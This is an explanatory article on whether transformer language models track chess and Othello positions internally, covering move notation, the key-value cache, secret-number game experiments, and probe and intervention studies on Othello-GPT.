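# Whether transformer language models keep an internal board state, and what that means for tracking a position over long games

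## Blindfold chess and the dispute over internal state

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Researchers have trained such models on board games written as bare lists of moves, and the models learn to continue most games legally. A move's legality depends on where the pieces are, which the lists do not include. The models must therefore infer the position somehow, and researchers disagree about whether a model keeps an internal representation of the board, what form it takes, and how long it lasts. Chess and Othello suit the question because the rules determine the true position after every move, so anyone can check a model against it.

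A chess player who hears the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 without seeing a board can say that a white knight stands on f3, that White is to move, and that White has 27 legal moves. The knight on f3 has five of them: it can go to d4, g1, g5 or h4, or capture the pawn on e5. The bishop on f1 also has five, along the diagonal that White's first move opened. The move list includes none of this information, and the entry "g1f3" gives only two squares. The player must infer that the piece is a knight from the starting arrangement and from the fact that no earlier move touched g1.

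### Position, history and notation

The model receives only the move history, which is the list of moves played so far. The position, or game state, is everything needed to know which moves are legal now. It includes the arrangement of the pieces, the side to move, the castling rights and any available en passant capture. If White's king moves to e2 and later returns to e1, the pieces may stand exactly as before, but White has lost the right to castle. A pawn that has just advanced two squares can be captured en passant, as if it had advanced one, but only on the next move.

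Three notations recur in the research.

| Notation | The example | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| UCI | e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 | history: source and target square of each move |
| Standard algebraic | 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 | history: piece and target square of each move |
| FEN | r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/4p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R w KQkq - 2 3 | position |

FEN lists the board from the eighth rank down to the first, with capitals for White's pieces and digits for runs of empty squares, so "5N2" for the third rank means a white knight on f3 and no other pieces on that rank. It then gives the side to move, the castling rights (here all four), the en passant square (none), the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number. *Chess-World-Model* (Walker and Lyons, 2026), a benchmark built from ten million real games, requires a model to reproduce all of this from the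 moves alone. FEN leaves out earlier positions, which matter only for draws by repetition.

The choice between the two move notations affects what an experimenter can test. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained models on UCI games because a source square identifies a single piece. Suppose the example continues d2d4 h7h6. In standard algebraic notation, a "B" at the start of White's next move could mean either bishop, whereas "f1" in UCI can mean only one. The experimenter can then check which target square the model predicts after "f1". A prediction of g1 suggests that the model has not tracked that the piece on f1 is a bishop, and a prediction of g2 means that it has not tracked the pawn there.

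Keeping a correct account of a changing situation from a sequence of actions is called state tracking. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write it as

s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t)

where x_t is the latest action, s_{t-1} the state before it and f the rule that joins them. In chess, s_0 is the starting position, x_3 in the example is g1f3, and f is the part of the rules that determines what a move does to the board.

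One can also find what is on a square without updating a board. To find what stands on f3, one can search the history for the last move that ended there and, if that move is g1f3, find what stood on g1 before it. Mozer and colleagues treat this lookup as different in kind from maintaining a state, and attention, the part of a transformer that retrieves earlier material, is very good at it. The lookup quickly gets awkward, though, because castling moves a rook whose squares UCI does not name, an en passant capture removes a pawn from a square that does not appear in the move, and a single bishop move may require checking five squares.

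### What a transformer can pass from one move to the next

A transformer works on tokens, the units into which software splits its input. Toshniwal and colleagues made each square name one token, so the example becomes eight tokens: e2, e4, e7, e5, g1, f3, b8, c6. The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in their main model), and passes it through a stack of layers (12 in that model). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total for a token is called its residual stream, and the numbers the network computes are called activations.

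Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a token draw on the vectors of earlier tokens, but not later ones, and a small feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. The model uses the last token's vector at the top of the stack to compute a probability for every possible next token. One run through the stack is a forward pass, and each new token requires one. For example, a pass after c6 might yield f1, which software appends to the list, and the next pass yields the target square. The vectors of earlier tokens do not change as new tokens are added, so software stores what later tokens will need from them in a key-value cache.

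*Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) describes two channels between tokens. Attention carries information upward, so what layer 5 produces at one token is available to layer 6 of every later token, but not to layer 3. Information can return to lower layers only through the token the model outputs, which is fed back in at the first layer. That token carries at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and just over 6 bits with the chess model's 77, which is enough to name a square but far too little to describe a board.

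If a transformer applied f literally, one move at a time, the position after g1f3 would depend on the position after e7e5, so the network would have to compute it at least one layer higher, and the position after b8c6 higher still. A 12-layer model would run out of layers within about a dozen moves. A recurrent model doesn't have this limit, because it carries a fixed-size state from one token to the next and overwrites it. Mozer and colleagues make this argument in general form, but with an exception. For some kinds of update, a series of steps collapses into one function of the starting state and the full history, s_t = g(s_0, x_1, ..., x_t), which a transformer can compute without using another layer for each move. Chess models that still play legal moves well past move 12 must be doing something other than applying f one move at a time.

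### The "board vision" post

The sceptical case reached a wide audience through a test of ChatGPT. Marcello described the test in *On Board Vision, Hollow Words, and the End of the World* (2022), which he posted on Facebook that December, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, and later reposted on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long interest in AI. Marcello used "board vision" to mean the ability to model concretely how things stand and how an action would change them. The prompt described a hypothetical game between Garry Kasparov and Hikaru Nakamura and gave the first moves, 1. e4 e5. ChatGPT continued with 2. Nf3 Nc6, a normal-looking opening that reaches the position used above.

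On move 10 Black put a bishop on g4, where a white pawn could take it for nothing, and neither side responded for several moves. This was bad chess but legal. On move 14 Black moved the pawn from f7 to f5, which was illegal because it exposed Black's king to White's bishop. The bishop had been on c4 since move 3, the king had been on g8 since castling on move 6, and only the pawn stood between them. Recognizing that the move was illegal requires knowing where the bishop and king were, based on moves much earlier in the list, and that the other squares between them were empty. The king's position has to be inferred from the castling move.

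Marcello concluded that such models produce "hollow words" with no picture of the world behind them, except where the training text happens to supply one. A bare move list supplies very little of that picture. A commenter, dxu, added that ChatGPT almost never found the first illegal move in a game that contained some, and suggested that ChatGPT's ability might differ in kind from board vision, so larger models would not necessarily acquire board vision.

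This forecast did not hold up well. Another commenter later reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related OpenAI model, played at about 1800 Elo, the level of a good club player, with around five illegal moves in 8,205. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a post arguing the opposite side, describes a game in which ChatGPT-3.5, given a suitable prompt, answered a deliberately bizarre opening with legal moves and gave checkmate on move 19. The post presents this one game as ample proof of an internal representation of the board.

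Neither the legal play nor the illegal pawn push settles whether the model keeps an internal board state. Legal play after such a bizarre opening shows that the model wasn't reciting memorised games, but it leaves open what kind of computation produced the moves. The illegal pawn push could occur even with a board state, because a model might encode the bishop on c4 and the king on g8 correctly and still fail to combine those facts when choosing a move.

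### Notecards and scratch memory

The commenters went from discussing what ChatGPT could do to discussing what should count as blindfold chess. One wanted a system that plays legal chess while holding the entire position within itself and "doesn't need a context", meaning text the model can look back on. This commenter compared a visible move list to a notecard the player may peek at, but would have accepted a buffer made of parameters or neurons. This standard doesn't settle whether a transformer qualifies, because its stored activations of earlier tokens are neither text nor a state that the model rewrites after each move.

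The main reply was that people could not pass such a test either. On this view, blindfold players take many mental steps between moves and go back over the game to correct errors, which looks more like writing notes to oneself than a single forward pass. dxu objected that the right comparison is with experts, and that they play blindfold at about a second and a half per move.

One expert's testimony supports both accounts, that blindfold players recompute a position from the moves and that they carry it forward in memory. George Koltanowski set world records for simultaneous blindfold play, with 30 games in 1931 and 34 in 1937. In an interview published in Hearst (2009), *Koltanowski's Answers to Binet's Questions*, he said at 91 that he repeated every move of a game to reconstruct its position, but only for the first ten moves or so, while several games might still look alike. After that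 he went straight to the position, without picturing a board: "I just know that there is a Knight on f3 on board 3". If he lost track of a position, he replayed the moves. This is one man's introspection, late in life, but experiments also support it. *The mind's eye in blindfold chess*, by Campitelli and Gobet, reviews work by the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma, who found that competing visual tasks disrupt players while they take in a position but not afterwards. His explanation was that the position has by then passed into long-term memory. So people both recompute and carry forward, as needed, and banning the notecard would ban part of what blindfold players do.

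Toshniwal and colleagues had measured the effect of taking the notecard away before the thread began. They gave models a game of 51 to 100 moves plus the source square of the next move, and counted how often the predicted target square was legal. A transformer trained on 200,000 games that could attend to the whole history scored 97.7%. Limiting attention to the latest 50 tokens, or 25 moves, lowered that to 95.8%. With 50,000 training games, the drop was larger, from 92.9% to 86.0%. A player who has the current position needs no history to find the legal moves, so in principle the limit need not have lowered the scores. These models were evidently getting something from the older moves. However, the limit doesn't block all older information, because some can still reach a token through others in its window whose own windows extended further back.

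The same experiment included an LSTM, which scored 93.4%. An LSTM is an older recurrent network that keeps only its running state, so it meets the commenter's condition exactly. Newer recurrent designs do better. Walker and Lyons found that they performed much better than the transformer in tests of small models that must output the full position.

Another commenter thought training could settle the matter. They proposed fine-tuning Babbage, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to imitate a chess program with commands for reporting what stands on a square or whether a move is legal, then never issuing those commands during play. They reasoned that the model would keep a board it never printed, because it would have to be able to report any square at any time. Their opponent replied that current language models do not work like that. The proposer partly agreed, expecting the model to rebuild the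 position for every token, which would be very wasteful.

Toshniwal and colleagues had already run a similar test. They inserted the moving piece's type into a random share of the training moves, 15% for the largest training set, and left it out of the test games. They could then add "N" to the end of a test game and see which square the model predicted. The model predicted the square of a movable piece of the right type and colour every time when given the type of the piece about to move, and 99.6% of the time when given other types. A transformer can therefore output piece locations that it has never written down. The score doesn't show whether the model computed the location before the "N" or only after it.

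### Five separate questions

The dispute combines at least five questions, and answering one does not settle the others. Both sides in the thread argued as though a single yes or no would answer them all.

- Is the position encoded? After b8c6, the activations may or may not contain the fact that a white knight stands on f3. Researchers look for it with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read the contents of a square from the activations.
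- Is it used? A fact can be present in the activations and have no effect on the output. The test is an intervention: change the activations so that they encode a bishop on f3, and see whether the predicted moves from that square switch from the knight's five to e2, g4 and h5.
- Is it faithful? The knight may be right and the castling rights wrong, or the whole board right in ordinary games and wrong in strange ones. Walker and Lyons point to earlier work in which good next-move predictions coexisted with an incoherent underlying state, and they test on random legal games for that reason.
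- Is it carried forward or recomputed? At the token c6, the model could take the position it had reached after g1f3 and alter two squares, or derive everything again from the eight tokens. The output might be identical.
- Does it last? Four moves are easy. A method that works for twenty moves may fail at eighty, because it needs more layers than the model has or because the model never met games of that length in training.

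## What the key-value cache stores and whether it is a memory of the position

Between forward passes, the software that runs a transformer keeps the list of tokens and the key-value cache. Anything a chess model carries from move to move about the position, beyond the moves themselves, must be in the cache, which has plenty of room for it. Whether the cache is a memory of the position depends on what the model stores there and how one defines memory.

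### How later tokens read earlier ones

Attention in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. A head multiplies a token's residual-stream vector by three matrices, fixed after training, to get three shorter vectors called the query, the key and the value. Queries and keys together determine which earlier tokens the current one draws on, and the values are what it receives from them. As Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, set it out, the head computes

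weight_j = softmax_j(q · k_j / √d)

output = Σ_j weight_j v_j

where q is the current token's query, k_j and v_j are the key and value of token j, d is the length of a key, and j runs over all tokens so far, including the current one. The product q · k_j is large when query and key point in similar directions, and the softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer passes the outputs of its heads through one more matrix and adds the result to the current token's residual stream.

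Suppose that after e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 White moves the same knight again, so the next token is f3. An attention head could match this token's query to the keys of earlier tokens for the same square, giving most of the weight to the f3 in g1f3. In the first layer, the value of that earlier f3 can reflect only the token itself and its place in the list, because its vector contains nothing else yet. In the second layer, the value can also include what the first layer's attention added, for instance that the token before it was g1 and that the piece is therefore a knight. This example illustrates what the mechanism allows and is not a finding about a particular model.

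The software stores the key and value of every token at every layer. It throws the query away, since no later token needs it. When a new token arrives, the model computes that token's own query, key and value in each layer, reads the stored ones and appends the new pair. If every head has its own keys and values, the cache grows by

2 × layers × width

numbers per token. The main chess model of Toshniwal and colleagues has the dimensions of GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, so each token adds 2 × 12 × 768 = 18,432 numbers. After 80 half-moves (40 by each side) at two tokens each, the cache holds about 2.9 million numbers. The placement of the pieces takes under 240 bits: each of the 64 squares has 13 possible contents, and 64 × log2 13 is about 237. At 16 bits per number, the cache is roughly 200,000 times that size.

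Many newer models save space by letting several heads share keys and values, though the cache still grows with every token. Google's Gemma 3-4B, with 34 layers and a width of 2,560, stores 69,632 numbers per token instead of the 174,080 given by the formula above.

### What the entries contain

The cached numbers add no information to the transcript. The model's matrices are fixed, so the tokens determine every key and value, and the cache can be deleted and recomputed from the move list and the model. Qasim and colleagues checked this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens from each model twice, once with the cache and once by rerunning the model on the whole text for every new token, always taking the most probable token. The outputs were identical for all six models, and generation without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long. In the chess case,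 160 tokens from a vocabulary of 77 can carry at most about 1,000 bits, so the 2.9 million cached numbers cannot contain more information than that about the game.

The key-value cache holds no information that the model could not recompute, and Qasim and colleagues conclude that it is "a speed optimisation and nothing more". But the cache also lets the model read a stored fact at a later token instead of working it out again within its fixed number of layers. Rebuilding the cache means repeating all the earlier computation, layer by layer. The paper's abstract refers to recomputing every layer's entries "from a single residual vector per token", but by its equations the entries at a given layer come from the vector entering that layer. With only the vectors entering the first layer, one has to run the model again.

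The deeper entries can therefore hold results that appear nowhere in the text. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers at Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while evaluating 3² − 2. They read its activations with a method that lists the words an activation makes the model likely to produce, now or later. At a token in the middle of "crookedly", the readout gave "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, although the model wrote neither.

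Later tokens can use such contents too. In another experiment, the researchers added the direction for a concept such as "lightning" to the activations of the user's message. When the model later had to say whether it had detected an injected thought, it named the concept in most trials, without having written the word earlier in its reply. Because the researchers planted that content, the result doesn't show that models routinely store facts for later use. The experiment also used a large general-purpose model, and a chess model may store different things.

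The model doesn't change a cache entry after writing it. If White's knight goes from f3 to e5, the entry for the earlier f3 token still encodes whatever it encoded before, possibly a knight on f3. The model can only add newer entries, and attention at every later token has to give those more weight.

Language models have difficulty retrieving the latest entry when many older ones precede it. *Unable to Forget* (2025) tested this by giving models a series of updates to the same keys and asking for the latest value of one key. With few updates, the wrong answers are mostly values from just before the last one. With many, accuracy falls sharply, and a large share of the wrong answers are values from the first few updates. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) compared how much old values interfere with recalling newer ones and how much new values interfere with recalling older ones. Interference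 from old values was stronger in all 39 models tested, the opposite of the usual pattern in people. Tracking a busy square such as e5 poses a similar problem, because the square has a series of occupants and only the last one matters for the current position. However, these tests used word lists and general-purpose models, so the results may not hold for a model trained only on chess, whose training strongly favours using the latest occupant.

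### Four meanings of "keeps a state"

People who say that a transformer keeps or does not keep a state may mean any of four things. The table applies each meaning to the moment after b8c6.

| Meaning | In the example | Does a standard transformer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| It stores the history | Entries for all eight tokens remain readable | Yes, by construction, up to the length limit of its input |
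| It stores derived facts | The entry for f3 includes the fact that the piece is a knight | Possible by construction; which facts it stores needs evidence |
| It encodes the current position at the latest token | The vector for c6 contains the whole board, the side to move and the castling rights | Needs evidence |
| It holds one fixed-size record and updates it | In a single record, b8 becomes empty and c6 gains a knight | No, because the cache grows and old entries stay |

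The formula s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t) doesn't separate these meanings. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (Zhou, 2026) treats the entire cache as s_t and defines f as appending the new keys and values. In that sense every transformer updates a state, but so does a scoresheet, where each new move is added to a list of moves.

The vector at the latest token has a fixed size, and its 768 numbers are more than enough to store a board, but the model does not update it from move to move. Each new token starts at the bottom of the stack with a fresh vector, and the model has to assemble the position in it again from the cache. Copying the position from the previous token's vector every time would run into the depth limit on applying f one move at a time. A recurrent model does keep an updated record, and *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation Under Partial Observability*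 (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) works out the least that record must contain. This includes facts that do not affect the current action but will matter later and that no later observation will supply. Castling rights, for example, can go unused for fifteen moves and then determine whether e1g1 is legal.

Another result from Qasim and colleagues limits what an experimenter can conclude from the latest token. They ran two prompts through a small model, one asking for the capital of Australia and one for the language spoken in France. At a chosen layer they replaced the second prompt's residual-stream vectors with the first's and let the model finish. Whichever layer they chose, the model answered "Canberra" with exactly the same probabilities as for the first prompt. The full set of vectors at a layer, one for each token, therefore determines the next output. An experimenter who finds no information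 about the white knight after looking only in the vector for c6 has not shown that the model lacks that information, because it may still be in the entry for f3, where a higher layer can read it.

### A secret that the text does not contain

In chess the moves determine the position, so a model that stores nothing useful and works out the position again at each token can play as legally as one that stores a great deal. This wouldn't work in a game where a player picks a secret number and says only that they have picked one, because nobody can work out the number from the conversation.

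Mozer and colleagues report two number-guessing games with Google's Gemini 3. The user asked the model to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to respond to guesses only with "higher", "lower" or "you got it". The Fast version answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, but no number is both below 41 and above 70. If "lower" described the guess rather than the number, the answers would fit anything from 61 to 69, so this game is weaker evidence of inconsistency than it first appears. The Thinking version, which writes out reasoning before it answers, chose 42 in its reasoning and correctly answered "lower" to 60. When the user then guessed 42, it answered "lower" again.

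Mozer and colleagues say that the Thinking version had its chosen number in its input and failed to use it, but this may be wrong. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026), the formal study that Mozer and colleagues cite, points out that standard chat interfaces discard a model's reasoning between turns. If Gemini's interface did the same, the 42 was no longer in the model's input when the second guess arrived.

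Baldelli and colleagues consider any agent whose reply depends only on the visible conversation. Suppose the agent is meant to be holding a secret number, 42 and 77 both fit everything said so far, and the user asks whether the number is above 50. The correct answer is no if the secret is 42 and yes if it is 77. But the visible conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent has the same probability of saying yes in both and cannot be certain to answer correctly in each. They prove that no such agent can guarantee both that its answers fit one fixed secret and that the transcript leaves more than one secret possible.

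The wording is a little too strong. An agent that always picks 37 satisfies both conditions, since its answers fit a fixed number that the transcript doesn't reveal. The argument excludes only a secret that differs between games with identical transcripts. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this narrower point with a model that has replied only "DONE" to a request to choose a number. The prompt and that reply determine the model's entire state, so the state can't contain a choice specific to this run. Software can rebuild the cache from the text for the same reason. A transformer could still compute a number from the text while producing "DONE", store it in the deeper cache entries and use it to answer every question. Like the knight on f3, that number would be derived from the text, and it would be the same in every replay.

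When asked to think of a number for a guessing game, the models people have tested do not appear to settle on one before the first question. Gunnar Zarncke proposed replaying the game with the sampling temperature at zero, so that the model always takes its most probable token and the conversation is the same up to the first question. The LessWrong post *there is no one there a simple experiment to convince* gives the results for a Mistral model. Its answer to one first question implied a number above fifty, while its answer to a different first question implied a number of fifty or less. The post reports the same outcome for Claude Opus 4.6 and presents it as evidence against consciousness in such models. Several commenters thought it showed something only about memory. One suggested that the model might be unable to pick a number without producing a token, or might store the number at so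 late a layer that only the few layers above could use it. The second possibility would also matter for chess, because a board that is correct only near the top of the stack would leave few layers to compute anything from it.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*. They told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10, then asked in separate conversations whether it was each of the ten numbers, 200 times per number. If the model had settled on a number before the question, the ten probabilities of a "yes" would add up to 1, however it had chosen. For seven models the sum was 0 because they always answered no. One version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with a sum of 1.085. At a low temperature it said yes to 7 about 90% of the time and almost never to anything else, which looks like a number computed from the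 text. But its sum rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell to 0.08 when the range was 1 to 20, so its good score for 1 to 10 was a coincidence.

In a second game, Huang and colleagues asked the model to think of an object and answer up to 250 comparison questions, such as whether the object was heavier than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average and finished 13.5% of its games without a contradiction. When they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, GPT-4o still finished only 27.5% of its games. A model that can read the object in its prompt has no need to remember it, so most of the failures must have a cause other than the lack of a stored object, although Huang and colleagues attribute them mainly to that.

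Baldelli and colleagues isolated the missing memory better. They had four open-weight models host Hangman, stopped each game after four turns, and copied the conversation into separate branches. In one branch they asked for the secret word. In each of the others they asked whether it was a particular word, chosen from five that fitted the clues. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. With only the visible conversation, the models passed 2% to 12% of the time. They passed 82% to 98% of the time when their private reasoning was kept in the input, and 76% to 100% when they had a short private note that they rewrote every turn. The same models could play once the word was in their input, so they failed because they had nowhere to store it.

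A chess model is never in this situation, because the list contains every move by both players. Failure at the number game therefore does not count against an internal board. The game shows that a confident report of an internal state, such as "I have chosen a number", is no evidence that the state exists.

### What a smaller memory would lose

A record of 237 bits that the model updates after each move looks far more economical than a cache of 47 million. Zhou proves what such economy costs. The proof concerns a model that reads a long list of pairs, each a key with a randomly chosen value, and must then return the value for any key. A state of S bits can carry at most S bits of information about the values. To return one of V equally likely values with an error rate of ε, the state must carry at least (1 − ε) log2 V − 1 bits about it, and since the values are independent, these amounts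 add up. The number of pairs n that the model can recall is therefore at most

n ≤ S / ((1 − ε) log2 V − 1)

however long the list is. If the values were random square names, a 240-bit record could return at most 48 of them with 99% accuracy.

Zhou presents this as a conflict between three aims: constant work per token, constant memory, and recall that grows with the length of the text. The bound assumes only the limit on memory. Work per token matters because a model with a small record could get around the bound by rereading the transcript for every query, which takes longer as the transcript grows. A standard transformer achieves the recall but not the other two aims, since its cache and the time needed to read it both grow with the game.

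A limit on memory size matters less for following a chess position than for recalling earlier moves, such as what White played on move 9. The number of bits in a position does not grow with the game, and the next legal moves depend only on the position. But if an error enters a small record, the record contains nothing that could be used to correct it. When Koltanowski lost track of a game, he could replay it because he still had the moves.

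Engineers often shrink a transformer's cache by deleting, or evicting, some of its entries. The effect on a game would depend on what the model had stored in the remaining ones. Suppose the software deletes the entries for g1 and f3, which record a knight's move. A model that looks up each square's last visitor would then have no record of the move and would put the knight back on g1. A model that had written the whole position into the vector for c6 would still have the full position. Most models probably fall somewhere between these two, since the performance of Toshniwal and colleagues' chess models fell only modestly under restricted attention, which suggests a mixture.

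Removing entries from the cache can severely damage a model's output in ordinary text. Qasim and colleagues tested five eviction methods on two small models with 512 tokens of context. Even when three quarters of the entries were kept, only 6% to 28% of the next 50 tokens matched those generated with the full cache. Exact matching is a harsh test, because one different word can change everything after it. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning, five models scored exactly as before with only the latest 64 tokens in the cache. A chess game resembles the harsher test in one respect, because a piece can stay in place for thirty moves and then determine whether a move is legal.

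Compression has a similar problem. Qasim and colleagues halved the number of independent dimensions in the keys and values, which preserved over 95% of their content by a standard mathematical measure, but the match with the original output fell to 15% or less. The small part they removed evidently contained distinctions that the output depended on. For a chess model, these might include which of two bishops had moved.

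Such losses are permanent only if the moves are also lost. Software that keeps the move list can delete the whole cache on move 40 and recompute it before move 41 by running the model once over the game so far.

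## Reading and editing the board inside a model trained on Othello

Most experiments that look for a board position inside a transformer use Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other, and the four central squares start with two discs of each colour. Black moves first. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a horizontal, vertical or diagonal line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and every trapped disc flips to the mover's colour. Discs never leave the board, so a game lasts at most 60 moves.

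A list of Othello moves gives only the square of each new disc. In chess, looking up the last move to a square often shows what is on it, but in Othello it shows only that the square is occupied, not the disc's current colour, because later moves elsewhere may have flipped the disc several times. Whether a move flipped it depends on the colours along the whole line at that moment. An Othello position is simpler than a chess position, with three possible contents for each square and no castling rights, but it is harder to get from the move list by lookup alone.

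### The model and its training games

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer they named Othello-GPT. It has 8 layers, each with 8 attention heads, and a width of 512. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) puts its size at 25.3 million parameters. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can put a disc. The vectors for these tokens start random, so nothing in the input indicates that C4 is next to B4 or that there is a board.

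One version of the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 games between human players from two online archives. On games kept out of training, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time for the version trained on random games, 5.17% for the version trained on human games, and 93.29% for an untrained network.

Othello has far too many possible games for the model to memorise them all, but Li and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. They removed every game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves, trained a new model on 20 million games that began with the other three, and tested it on the missing quarter of the game tree. The error rate was 0.02%. The training games may have included some of the same positions, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board, but they included none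 of the same sequences. The model must therefore have been computing something from the moves.

### Reading the board with a probe

To find out whether that something included the board, Li and colleagues trained probes. They ran the model on many games, recorded its activations at the latest token and paired each recording with the true board. Each square had its own probe, which learned to tell whether the square was empty, black or white. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

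p = softmax(W x)

Here x is the residual-stream vector after some layer, a list of 512 numbers, and W is a table of weights with three rows of 512. Each row gives one score, a weighted sum of x, and the softmax turns the three scores into probabilities. We can also think of each row as a direction in the 512-dimensional space of activations, with a higher score the further x lies along it. A full board has 64 squares, so it takes 64 × 3 = 192 such directions.

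The probe's simplicity matters because it is trained on the correct board states. The activations contain information about the moves, and the moves determine the board, so a sufficiently powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello and work out a board that the model never computed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises this concern about Othello-GPT. A linear probe only computes weighted sums of the activations, so it can't work out that a disc flipped because of the colour of another disc three squares away. If it reads the board correctly, the model has already computed those flips. The model's next layer can also use anything that a linear probe can read, because every attention head and feed-forward network starts by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix.

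The linear probes did badly. At the best layer they got 20.4% of squares wrong, compared with 26.7% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then tried a nonlinear probe with two layers of weights:

p = softmax(W₁ ReLU(W₂ x))

The ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which lets the probe respond to combinations of facts. The probe's error fell to 1.7% after the seventh layer of the model trained on random games, and to 9.4% at best in the model trained on human games. On the untrained network, it never fell below 25.4%.

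The untrained network also serves as a control for whether the nonlinear probe was working out the flips from the moves by itself. The untrained network's activations also contain the moves, in scrambled form, but the nonlinear probe recovered hardly more of the board from them than the linear probe did, so it was evidently not doing this. The control isn't perfect, because training might put the moves into a form that makes the board easier to compute and still leave the last steps to the probe. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained model encodes the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

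### From black and white to mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) overturned that conclusion about the form less than a year later. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, they used the same trained model but changed the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for Black and White at alternating tokens, and the rule for a legal move is the same for both. The useful distinction is therefore between the discs of the player about to move ("mine") and the opponent's discs ("yours").

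A two-move game shows the difference. Li and colleagues name squares by row letter, counted from the top, and then column number, so C4 lies directly below B4. Black starts with discs on D4 and E5, and White with discs on D5 and E4. Black plays C5, which flips D5. White replies C4, which flips D4.

| Square | After Black's C5, White to move | After White's C4, Black to move |
|---|---|---|
| D5 | black, so "yours" | black, so "mine" |
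| E4 | white, so "mine" | white, so "yours" |
| D4 | black, so "yours" | white, so "yours" |

The disc on D5 stays black but changes from "yours" to "mine", while the disc on D4 changes colour and stays "yours". Suppose the model has a direction that is positive when D5 is "mine" and negative when it is "yours". To extract D5's colour, a probe would have to read the direction one way when Black is to move and the opposite way when White is. A linear probe can't do this because its weights are fixed, but a nonlinear probe can, which explains why the original nonlinear probes succeeded.

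The scores fit this explanation closely. With black and white as labels, the linear probes of Nanda and colleagues were right about 75% of the time. About 47% of squares are empty in an average position, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 74% of the time. With "mine" and "yours" as labels, accuracy was 90.9% after the first layer, 99% after the fifth and 99.6% after the seventh. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) reports almost identical figures for a separately trained model of the same size.

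The attention heads show the same division. Many attend only to every second earlier token, which amounts to attending to one player's moves. In Hazineh and colleagues' model, nearly all the heads in the third and fourth layers did this.

An accuracy of 99% is hard to interpret without knowing what a method that ignores flips would score. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured this baseline by predicting each square from which player had placed the disc there, ignoring any later flips. The baseline was right 80% of the time for black and white, so the original type of linear probe, at 74% in Garg's test, did worse. For "mine" and "yours", the baseline scored 81% and the linear probe 99%. By Garg's calculation, the probe closed 92% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. The activations therefore contain the effects of the flips in a form that can be recovered with a weighted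 sum.

These figures are for single squares. At 99.6% accuracy per square, all 64 squares would be right only about 77% of the time if errors were independent. The errors are not spread evenly, though, and Nanda and colleagues found that accuracy drops towards the end of the game.

### Editing one square

Li and colleagues then tested by intervention whether the model uses the board that the probes read. The two-move game can illustrate the steps.

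1. Give the model the moves C5 C4. Black now has five legal moves: B3, C3, D3, E3 and F3.
2. Choose a change to one square, for example turning the disc on D4 from white to black.
3. Work out the legal moves on the changed board from the rules. D3 is no longer legal, because the white disc it would have trapped is gone. B4 and F4 become legal, because each now traps one white disc against the black one on D4.
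4. Leave the move list alone and change the activations at the latest token until the probe reads D4 as "mine".
5. Let the remaining layers run, and compare the predicted moves with the legal moves on the changed board.

If the encoded board has no influence on the output, the predictions stay the same and contain three errors: D3 is wrongly included, and B4 and F4 are missing. If later layers use the encoded board, the predictions switch to the new list. The changed board cannot occur in any game. Six discs mean that two moves have been played, and White's first move always leaves White with at least three discs, but here White has two. So the model cannot have learned the right answer for this board from its training games.

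To make the edit, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps:

x' = x − α ∂L/∂x

L measures how far the probe's reading is from the changed board, and α is the step size. They repeated this after the fourth layer and every later one, because later layers would otherwise restore the square's original contents from unedited activations. They tried 1,000 edits on positions that can arise in legal play and 1,000 on positions that cannot.

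Nanda and colleagues used a simpler edit. They multiplied the probe's direction for the square's new contents by a constant and added the result to the residual stream at each layer. They also tried erasing a disc, although no move in Othello removes one.

| Edit | Average errors with no edit | Average errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, positions reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
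| Li and colleagues, unreachable positions | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

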